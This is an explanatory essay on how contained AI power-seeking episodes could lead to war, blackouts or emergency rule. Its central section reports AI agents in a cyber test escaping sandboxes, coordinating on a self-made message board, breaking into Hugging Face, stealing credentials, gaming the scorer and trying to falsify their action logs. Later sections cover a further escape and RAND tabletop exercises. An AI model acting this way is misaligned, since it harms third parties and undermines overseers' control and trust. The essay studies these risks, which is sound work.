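# Indirect catastrophe from contained AI power-seeking episodes

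## What a contained episode is and how it could still cause a catastrophe

A contained power-seeking episode is an incident in which an AI system gains or keeps resources, access or influence that its developers and users did not intend it to have, and people detect and reverse this before it becomes permanent. Writing on catastrophic risk from AI deals mostly with cases where the reversal fails and AI systems end up in charge. But a contained episode could still cause a catastrophe if it sets off a war or a long blackout before people reverse it. The reaction may also do more damage than the AI system did, for example if a government takes emergency powers and keeps them, or if rival countries race to build stronger systems with less care.

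In a hypothetical example, a shipping company uses an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself, to route its fleet. More computing power gives better routes, so the agent takes a password from an old email and starts copies of itself on other firms' servers. Some of those servers belong to an electricity company in a neighbouring country. Eleven days later an engineer notices the traffic. The firms delete every copy and change their passwords.

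What the agent did is power-seeking. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses an electricity grid to show what counts as power-seeking in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). If a flaw in an AI system's objectives leads it to send power to town A and none to town B during storms, people may suffer, but the system is not seeking power. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into more computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid. Carlsmith also requires that a problem with the system's objectives cause the behaviour. The definition above drops that condition because a government that finds an intruder in its grid will react to the intrusion, whatever went wrong inside the software.

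The episode is contained because the firms got everything back. If the copies had spread faster than anyone could delete them, until humans no longer decided anything important, the result would have been a direct catastrophe, meaning one in which the AI system's takeover is itself the catastrophe. But an indirect catastrophe could happen even if the deletion works. For example, the neighbouring country might be in a border dispute and mistake the copies in its electricity company for the first stage of an attack. It strikes back, the war turns nuclear, and a large share of humanity dies. This catastrophe is indirect because the consequences of the episode caused it and no AI system gained anything from it.

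If the survivors can rebuild, the war is a global catastrophe but not an existential one. An existential catastrophe drastically and permanently reduces how well humanity's future could go. The philosopher Toby Ord describes it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), covers more than extinction. A permanent collapse or a lasting dystopia would also qualify. If the government at home used the shipping episode to take control of every computer network and never gave up that control, the result could be an existential catastrophe years after the last copy of the agent stopped running.

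Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control", and whether a contained episode counts depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term to AI systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", which includes episodes that people reverse at extreme cost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is stricter, requiring that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish three grades. A "Deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain; "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and people can contain it only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost; "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as extinction. Eleven days on other firms' servers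 would be a Deviation, but the war that followed would be severe, so the size of an episode is a poor guide to the size of its consequences. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) comes closest to the idea of indirect catastrophe, arguing that humans can lose control through AI disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

### The gap between premise 4 and premise 5

Carlsmith's report is also the best-known attempt to set out the takeover argument step by step. He asks what would have to be true for power-seeking AI to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and gives six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

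1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, and that make plans with a fairly accurate picture of what power would do for those plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
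4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six premises, so only worlds in which all six hold add to his total. Suppose premise 4 holds but premise 5 fails. AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina by his comparison, and then people regain control. His calculation counts this as a world without catastrophe, which is correct if catastrophe means takeover. But the damage would still hurt people, governments would blame someone and respond, and the argument has no premise about what would follow.

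Carlsmith deliberately left out catastrophes that contained episodes cause indirectly. He describes his subject as "a very specific type of worry" and grants that AI could lead to existential catastrophe in other ways. He also calls his estimate a lower bound, but his examples of what it leaves out are other routes to takeover, such as a system that escapes the laboratory before anyone decides to deploy it.

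Contained episodes can also be far smaller than premise 4 requires. The invented shipping agent did almost no damage itself, and a system can break in somewhere before its developer has released it or sold anything. In a real episode in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Correction

Carlsmith uses "correction" for what happens between premises 4 and 5, when people notice that a system is seeking power and prevent it from getting or keeping that power. The effort and sacrifice this requires vary enormously. A laboratory that catches a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down. A system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers is much harder to remove, and Carlsmith imagines a case in which people could destroy the last copies only by shutting down the internet or wrecking every existing computer. If the sacrifice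 is great enough, people may prefer to let the system keep part of the power it took. They are then sharing power with it, and the episode is no longer contained.

Serious incidents would also change the conditions in which people build the next system. Carlsmith thinks companies might recall products, legislatures might pass laws, and governments might sign treaties. A frightening enough failure could bring worldwide bans on certain automated systems, which nobody would consider otherwise. He calls such responses corrective feedback loops and gives two precedents. Countries cut back on nuclear power after well-known accidents, and humanity has so far mostly avoided cloning people.

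He thinks such loops could well be enough to avert catastrophe, but he also describes how they might fail. Capabilities may rise so fast that nobody has time to learn from one failure before the next. Safe methods may cost more than risky ones, so that careful developers fall behind. He also suspects that the retreat from nuclear power did more harm than good. If he is right, people could contain an AI episode and still do damage through policy overreaction, a response whose harms outweigh its benefits.

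### Routes from a reversed episode to catastrophe

One route is an international crisis or a war. Copies of an unknown program inside the neighbouring country's electricity company would look to that country's leaders much like the work of a hostile intelligence service. In a crisis, they may not think they have time to work out who or what caused the attack. Even if they correctly trace it to the agent, they may still hold the shipping company's government responsible, or may not believe that the agent acted without orders.

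Damage to infrastructure could cause a catastrophe even without a hostile government. If the agent's copies slow down the computers that balance supply and demand on the grid, one power line may trip and push its load onto others until they trip as well. Deleting the agent does not restart the power stations that shut down in this cascading failure. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that losing digital infrastructure could bring down supply chains, and that losing electric power could threaten the means of survival of billions of people.

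An episode also shows what AI systems can do, which may speed up the race to build them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the perception of an AI arms race between great powers could do harm even if neither side's fears are justified. It could make international coordination harder, discourage safety precautions, draw money into autonomous weapons and eventually make armed conflict more likely. A government that learns of the shipping agent may conclude that such agents are dangerous, but it may also conclude that it needs better ones than its rival has.

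Another route is concentrated emergency power, which is authority that a government takes in a crisis and that normal law would deny it. Officials trying to find every copy of the agent may demand access to private networks and the right to command the companies that run them. That access would remain after the copies are gone. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how AI surveillance, such as face recognition and predictive policing, already adds to what states know about their citizens and can do to them. This route could lead to a permanent dystopia without a battle or a blackout.

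Countermeasures can also cause harm. In 2021 criminals got into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) recounts that they never touched the pipeline's controls. The operator itself stopped the flow of fuel, and shortages and panic buying followed. Gruetzemacher's plan for the worst AI incidents goes much further. It includes shutting down power and production, and it accepts catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an existential outcome. Such a shutdown could be the right decision, but it could also cause a global catastrophe even if it stopped the AI.

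### Contained episodes as risk factors

Most of these outcomes would not themselves be existential catastrophes, but they could be what Ord calls risk factors in *The Precipice* (2020). A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. The opposite is a security factor, which makes an existential catastrophe less likely (see the reference entry *Existential risk factor*).

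Ord took the idea from public health, where researchers sort illness by disease but also ask how much illness of every kind would disappear if nobody smoked. His main example is war between great powers. He puts total existential risk over the coming century at about one in six, and guesses that removing great-power war might eliminate as much as a tenth of that risk. War would then contribute up to 1/6 × 1/10, or about 1.7 percentage points, even though it isn't on a list of risks sorted by direct cause.

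The same subtraction applies to a contained episode. Let *R*₁ be the probability of existential catastrophe in a world where the episode happens, and *R*₀ the probability in the same world without it. The episode is a risk factor if *R*₁ − *R*₀ is positive and a security factor if it is negative.

An episode's effect on the risk is easy to confuse with what the episode reveals about the risk. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord separates changes that people cause in a risk from changes in what they know about it. Cutting carbon emissions made extreme warming less likely, whereas better estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon showed that it had been less likely all along. Similarly, catching an AI agent using a stolen password shows that the danger was greater than people thought. Everyone's estimate should rise, but the part of the rise that comes from this evidence does not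 belong in *R*₁ − *R*₀, which counts only what the episode causes.

A contained episode could still lead to a takeover by other AI systems. Carlsmith notes that other misaligned systems may behave well as long as misbehaving would get them caught. If an earlier episode has thrown society into enough disorder, they have a better chance of taking over.

### The case that contained episodes make the world safer

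A contained episode may well make catastrophe less likely. It can serve as a warning shot, which is a contained failure that gives evidence of a larger danger and may prompt people to act on it. Carlsmith explains why such failures might come early. Weaker systems are easier to correct and worse at predicting when somebody will catch them, so their failures tend to happen while the damage is still small. These failures also give researchers a concrete problem and time to study it. Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and would then presumably stop building systems that keep failing in the same way.

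Contained episodes may also matter politically, because governments are bad at regulating dangers that nobody has seen. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that politicians may discuss pauses in development, limits on deployment and compulsory oversight only after a concrete incident, when they can respond to a failure instead of a forecast. On this view, a history without contained episodes would not be reassuring, because the first failure anyone noticed might be irreversible.

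Simple arithmetic can support this view even when the episode does serious harm. In an invented example, the risk of takeover is 10 per cent, and the laws that follow an episode cut it by a fifth, or 2 percentage points. If the episode also adds a 1 per cent chance of great-power war, and one such war in ten leads to existential catastrophe, that adds back 0.1 points of risk. A warning is worth more if one's estimate of takeover risk is higher.

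That sum depends almost entirely on the cut of a fifth, and there are good reasons to doubt that cut. Ord reports that many people in biosecurity expected Covid to bring a burst of excessive caution, followed by neglect. Even the burst didn't happen. Spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that the response to AI warnings will either be minimal or backfire disastrously. According to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, people take an event as a warning only if they already understand what such an event would mean.

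*Warning shots for AI existential risk* turns these doubts into a list of conditions. An event lowers the risk from superintelligence only if it comes early enough, makes a strong and sudden impression, surprises people, looks to them like the work of AI, and turns them against further AI development. Somebody must also have a policy ready. The shipping agent episode would not meet these conditions, because hardly anyone outside the firms involved would remember it. If it set off a war, people would remember the war and be angry at the enemy rather than at AI. Attacks on infrastructure are also weak warnings because the obvious response is to buy more AI for defence.

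Carlsmith also worries that if developers respond to a lying system by penalising the lies they catch, they may teach it to lie only in ways they don't detect. Later systems would then look safer than they are.

So the optimistic case is strongest for an episode that alarms people but does little harm, and it is unclear how often an episode does both. An incident big enough to bring about a treaty may also be big enough to start a war or justify a state of emergency. The sign of *R*₁ − *R*₀ probably differs from one episode to the next.

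### Questions to ask of each case

Past disasters, crisis exercises and the AI incidents of 2026 can narrow this down, provided one asks the same things of each:

- What was the trigger? A small trigger with enormous consequences points to the surrounding conditions, such as the border dispute in the shipping example, more than to the event itself.
- What carried the harm further? It might be a mistaken attribution, an overloaded power line, or a law passed in a hurry.
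- What stopped it? A brake that worked on human adversaries or on a failing machine may not exist for an AI system that copies itself.
- Was the harm permanent? This separates a global catastrophe from an existential one, and for emergency powers the answer may take decades to appear.

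## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and training data. The agents copied private files and took passwords and access keys. Nobody had asked them to do this. For a week after the break-in ended, neither company knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

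The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, each built around a known flaw in real software. An agent has to turn the flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI uses such tests to find out how dangerous a model could be, so it ran this one without some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have cut it off from the internet and from the other agents. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, accounted for roughly 5 per cent.

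### Smaller incidents in May and June

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble started during training. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note on a shared internal service, which agents used to install software, asking whether other agents had the file. Others found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet, and at about that time an OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board. On-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary, according to OpenAI's longer technical report.

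Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the shared service. The next day, staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

This outage was itself a contained episode, and OpenAI repaired the damage within days. But the leaders who handled it did not realize that agents were talking to one another, so OpenAI fixed the software without changing the models. The research model had been in training while the message board existed, and on 8 July its agents built a new one.

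### The break-in

The agents then got past OpenAI's isolation measures again and reached the internet, where they looked for anything that might help them with the test. They inferred that Hugging Face might host it. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. On 11 July agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers for the first time, and in under 13 hours they went from a foothold in one place to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

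By OpenAI's count, the models ran code on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face. They downloaded four private code repositories, publicly exposed a copy of some private test data, and collected credentials for cloud accounts, the internal network and the staff messaging system. They also edited a private code repository, but the change never reached the live product. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had used four accounts on four other services as part of the same attack. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or on its products.

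The agents did far less harm than their access allowed. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. It also quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account and kept coming back to the fact that every time the agents sent a destructive command to the cloud systems, they used a setting that simulates the command without carrying it out.

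It is unclear how much of the containment was due to human intervention. Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out on 13 July, but a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, had already stopped running around the start of 12 July. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, investigated with the safety group Redwood Research but could not find out why these agents had stopped, according to its full report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hugging Face's job may have been easier on 13 July than it would have been two days before.

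OpenAI had still noticed nothing. From 13 July the agents turned to OpenAI's own research network, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a cluster there. On the same day a different research model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to take back administrator access to the shared service. Anything a clean-up misses can therefore help the next system gain access, even if that system would not have found its own way in.

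### Seven days without a culprit

The two companies worked out who was responsible in these steps:

- On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. It blamed an autonomous agent system, said that it did not know which model powered the agents, and reported the matter to law enforcement.
- On 17 July OpenAI got in touch with Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.
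- On 19 July an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's own network started an investigation. Nothing at that point tied it to Hugging Face.
- On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. It had also come across the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server.
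- On 21 July OpenAI said publicly that its models had done it.

Hugging Face quickly recognised that the intruder was a machine, but that told it little about who was behind the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes its guess on 16 July that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. In both cases, Hugging Face assumed that a person had chosen a model and aimed it at the company. It did not mention the possibility of a laboratory test gone wrong, and the inquiry of 17 July suggests that this hadn't occurred to OpenAI either.

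The companies found the answer by comparing private records of the credentials and the storage account. Neither had conclusive evidence until then, and they could make the comparison because they were on good terms and OpenAI was willing to admit fault. Both were also American. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that the only Chinese element was on the defenders' side. Anthropic's models had refused much of the work of analysing the attack because of their safety rules, so Hugging Face used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If a Chinese laboratory's test agents had broken into an American company, the laboratory might not have confessed, and if it had said the attack was an accident, American officials might not have believed it.

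The delay did little harm in July because the attack was over before the public search for a culprit began, so nobody had to decide on a response while the servers were still under attack. A week's delay would be far too long in a military crisis.

### Was it power-seeking?

OpenAI mainly describes the incident as cheating, specifically reward hacking, which means completing a task in an unintended way to get a higher score. Many of the tasks gave the models a reason to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board during the incident. METR found that the agents who started looking for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. The research model rarely gave up. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common in one of its training runs and that the training had then rewarded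 it.

METR agrees with OpenAI that the agents were trying to beat the test, but disagrees about what they wanted from Hugging Face. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said they went there for the solutions. METR concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task. They then read the published paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they tried to make a cheat look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so their first method would have worked without the break-in.

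Roughly 1,200 agents used the board in the days that METR studied, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for a few hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined quickly. They often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task and that the attack was wrong, but joined anyway, partly because the results might be useful to everyone and partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, to get information for the group. OpenAI also describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials for the group.

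The episode involved both cheating and power-seeking, because the agents gained access in order to cheat. It counts as power-seeking because OpenAI had not intended them to have internet access, administrator rights or another company's passwords. It probably also meets Carlsmith's stricter test, since a model that has learned to value a passing score over staying within its task seems to have a faulty objective.

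But the agents sought power for a narrow purpose. METR attributes the drop in activity at Hugging Face partly to the agents finding nothing there that helped them trick the scorer. Agents that wanted access more broadly would have had good reason to stay. Many of the agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to deceive the scorer rather than escape human oversight, and Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A few refused to take part, and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

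METR and Redwood's findings deserve more weight than OpenAI's own account, but their investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, which they needed because there was too much material to read themselves, and they warn that these AI assistants were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers could not question the main research model. Their agreement also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is what one would most like to know. The July evidence shows that agents will seize access for a trivial end, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would try to keep that access against determined opposition.

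### OpenAI's reaction

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked the test the next day. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down every job that used the research model's family and locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It stopped all training of the model and its derivatives on 25 July, and on 29 July it found one more version still running. Finding every version took ten days from the first alert, even though OpenAI was cooperative and had full control of its own computers.

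OpenAI then slowed its other work. On 18 August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and separate evidence that Astra might cross the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in its safety framework, so it might have paused even without the break-in.

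The most useful change was probably in monitoring. OpenAI already had automated systems that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors.

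A real incident tested the new system on 20 September, when an agent assigned to look up information got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. An alert went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI judged the episode less severe than the earlier ones but still paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also abandoned the training run.

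That is a large improvement on the spring, when almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the end of the tests. The agent's behaviour is less encouraging, because it attempted an escape even though its training had already penalised this kind of escape. The response after the alert did not go smoothly either, if the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) is right that the kill switch failed. OpenAI wrote in November that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

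### A similar incident at a government institute

Days after OpenAI's admission, a similar incident occurred inside the British government. On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (INC-2026-07-28-01) describes agents in a cyber test taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In a second post, Willison (2026) quotes AISI's count of 19 such cases in 122 attempts at two challenges. None of the actions succeeded, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

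The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not broken out of anything, and the case is weaker evidence of power-seeking than OpenAI's. (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access during tests that summer, after somebody connected them to the internet by mistake.) But the British case is more worrying than OpenAI's for the risk of an international crisis, because an organisation that traced the activity to its source would have found a government agency, and an innocent explanation from a government is easy to doubt.

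### How far the July episode got

Mistaken attribution is one way a contained episode can lead to catastrophe, and this incident went further along that route than any other. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it and published incorrect guesses. But nobody acted on them, and the case went to the police rather than to a military command.

The agents caused only a small infrastructure failure. They overloaded one service inside one company, and OpenAI rebuilt it in a few days. But they had administrator-level access to systems that many AI developers rely on, so they could have caused a much larger failure if their aim had been more destructive. The political response began with calls for regulation, as in Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), and bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act. Legislatures ordinarily respond to accidents this way, and it falls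 far short of emergency rule. OpenAI slowed down, although a pause at one company may let its competitors catch up.

Neither company has published an estimate of the damage. The closest figure comes from ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, which reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences. The request does not measure the loss, but even if all of it counted as damage, it would be one ten-thousandth of the trillion dollars that Carlsmith uses to illustrate "high-impact" power-seeking.

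OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which seems a fair description for its own laboratory. The incident did little harm but caused real alarm, and the company now catches such behaviour much sooner. Yet the incidents of May, June and early July were also warnings, and OpenAI went on testing after each of them. That changed only after a break-in at another company and a public admission. Even then, one lesson both companies drew was that defenders need more AI. Delangue wants every defender to have broad access to it, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models.

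## RAND's exercise on an attack that nobody can attribute

More than a year before the break-in at Hugging Face, the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, ran an exercise on a much worse case. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how American officials and analysts advised an imaginary president after a deadly cyberattack of unknown origin. Their advice depended heavily on whom they blamed.

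### How the exercise worked

Robot Insurgency is a tabletop exercise, in which people hear about an invented crisis and talk through what they would do. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results on 22 October. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

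In the first turn, somebody has attacked computer-controlled machines, including driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, there is disruption across the United States, and reports of similar attacks are coming in from other countries. The intelligence agencies don't know who did it.

The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

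By then the episode is not contained, and many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The first turn matters more for indirect catastrophe because it would look the same if the agents were much weaker. If an agent caused 26 deaths and engineers deleted it a few days later, the officials who met on the first day would still have had to choose a response without knowing about the agent.

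### Why the players needed to know who did it

The players in every run discussed who was the likeliest culprit, and they wanted a different response for each suspect.

They considered the attack an act of war if China was responsible, and wanted a forceful response that would pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They presumably reasoned that China would not cripple American infrastructure for its own sake and might be trying to keep the United States busy while it moved on Taiwan, in which case American forces would have to move first.

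The players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China, if terrorists were responsible. If a rogue AI agent had carried out the attack, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

The players thought that the United States could not do both. To lock down networks together, the two governments would have to tell each other which of their systems were compromised, and neither would do that while the other was mobilising against it. The table shows what each choice could lead to.

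| | China did it | A rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| **Mobilise against China** | May stop a move on Taiwan | Threatens an innocent nuclear power and loses its help |
| **Cooperate with China** | Gives the attacker time and information | Best chance of stopping the agent |

Leaders could choose wrongly here without believing anything false. Let *p* be the probability they give to China's guilt, *L* the loss if China is guilty and they cooperate with it, and *M* the loss if China is innocent and they mobilise against it. If they want to minimise expected loss, they should mobilise when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *M*. If they think being caught unprepared over Taiwan would be three times as bad as a mistaken mobilisation, they would mobilise whenever *p* was above one quarter, even if they thought China was probably innocent. These numbers are invented, but a government that reasons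 this way could act against the wrong country on a suspicion it knows to be weak.

Some of the conflict would remain even with a correct attribution. The players also worried that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and asked for ways to deter this. Deterrence usually means showing a readiness to fight, which makes it harder to ask the same country for help.

### Fear of another attack

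Players in all four runs also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. They said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive responses, and towards preventive action even if that action was disruptive.

This fear makes mistaken attribution more dangerous, because working out who did it takes time. If an intelligence chief asks for three more days, people might die while the president waits. The president is therefore likely to decide early, when the evidence is weakest.

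RAND's one-week gap turned out to be realistic, since the search for the culprit in July 2026 took about as long. A government with 26 dead citizens would investigate much harder than two companies did, but it might have to get the evidence from a rival state. Some experts think there could be far less time than that. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports their proposals, which include a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI and a requirement that humans control any cyberattack with serious consequences.

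### Steps that seemed safe whoever was responsible

Because the players could not tell who was to blame, they looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever had attacked. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military systems such as command and communications. They also wanted to isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and to plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

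These steps are attractive mainly because the next attack would be likely to do less damage, so leaders could wait longer for the investigators. But the steps also carry risks. A country that expects to start a war would also secure its military communications, so China would have to guess whether the move was defensive or a preparation for war. The players also did not know how much economic harm their emergency measures would do.

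They also wanted a back channel to China for talking about rogue AI, set up before any crisis. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to create a similar channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. But as of mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

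A channel like this helps only if the country that sends the warning knows that its own model is responsible. In the days after the Hugging Face break-in, the American government would have had no such warning to send. The other side would also have to believe the warning, and it would have to reach them. Players in one of RAND's runs pointed out that a rogue agent able to do everything described in the second turn would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications.

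### Why leaders might blame a rival first

RAND's exercise does not show how often leaders would pick the wrong culprit, but there are several reasons to expect mistakes.

Officials may not believe that a rogue AI carried out an attack, even when it did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers have no experience of superintelligent AI, are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and may therefore underestimate the risk of rogue AI. An official who thinks this way will look for a human enemy, as even Hugging Face did. The July incident should make this mistake less common, since officials now have a real precedent. But it also makes it easier for a guilty government to claim that its model escaped.

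The technical evidence may not help much either. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the victim of an AI agent can typically see what the agent did but not who deployed it. If an agent probes a company's systems, the company has a record of the requests but nothing that leads to the agent's owner.

Investigators therefore often rely on attackers' habits. Hacking groups that work for states tend to use recognisable techniques, which governments have used as part of the basis for sanctions and indictments. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) reports that an AI agent can imitate such a group's documented habits well enough that 55 to 80 per cent of the traces it leaves are consistent with that group, and the person directing it needs no special skill. The paper also predicts that different attackers' traces will become more alike as they all adopt similar agents. This could mislead investigators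 even if nobody was trying to frame anyone. For example, if a runaway agent happened to use the same techniques as a Chinese group, its attack might appear to come from China.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that nobody could expect to get away with a nuclear attack, because satellites can detect a missile launch and forensic work can help trace a weapon. The paper warns that AI may take away confidence that attackers can be identified, and that AI-enabled attacks below the level of open war could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual steps in between.

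The country responsible for an accident might also keep quiet about it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models played the leaders of two rival states in simulated nuclear crises. In 18 of 21 games, the rules made a state escalate further than its leader had chosen. The model leading that state knew this was an accident, and its instructions prompted it to consider telling the other side. No model did so explicitly, and opponents tended to read the accidents as deliberate. Human leaders might behave better than these models, although scholars of international relations have documented the same bias in people. A government that took advice from such models in a crisis could find the bias harder to correct.

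### The Institute for Security and Technology's simulation

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a simulation at a conference in Washington on 8 April 2025. According to its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the players began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. They later saw signs of foreign interference and hints that China might have built artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at every kind of intellectual work.

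RAND's players started with an attack and had to consider whether a rogue AI was behind it, while the institute's players started with a possible rogue AI and had to consider whether a foreign state was behind it. A rogue AI and a foreign state could both be involved, for example if a foreign intelligence service tampered with a model that then did things the service never intended. RAND's choice between China and a rogue AI leaves out such cases, and it is hard to say whether fighting or cooperating would be right in them.

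The simulation also had people playing China, the CIA and the State Department. This could have shown whether the two sides misread each other, but the institute's account describes only the questions the teams argued over, not what they decided. It quotes one participant, Peter Huang, as saying there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies.

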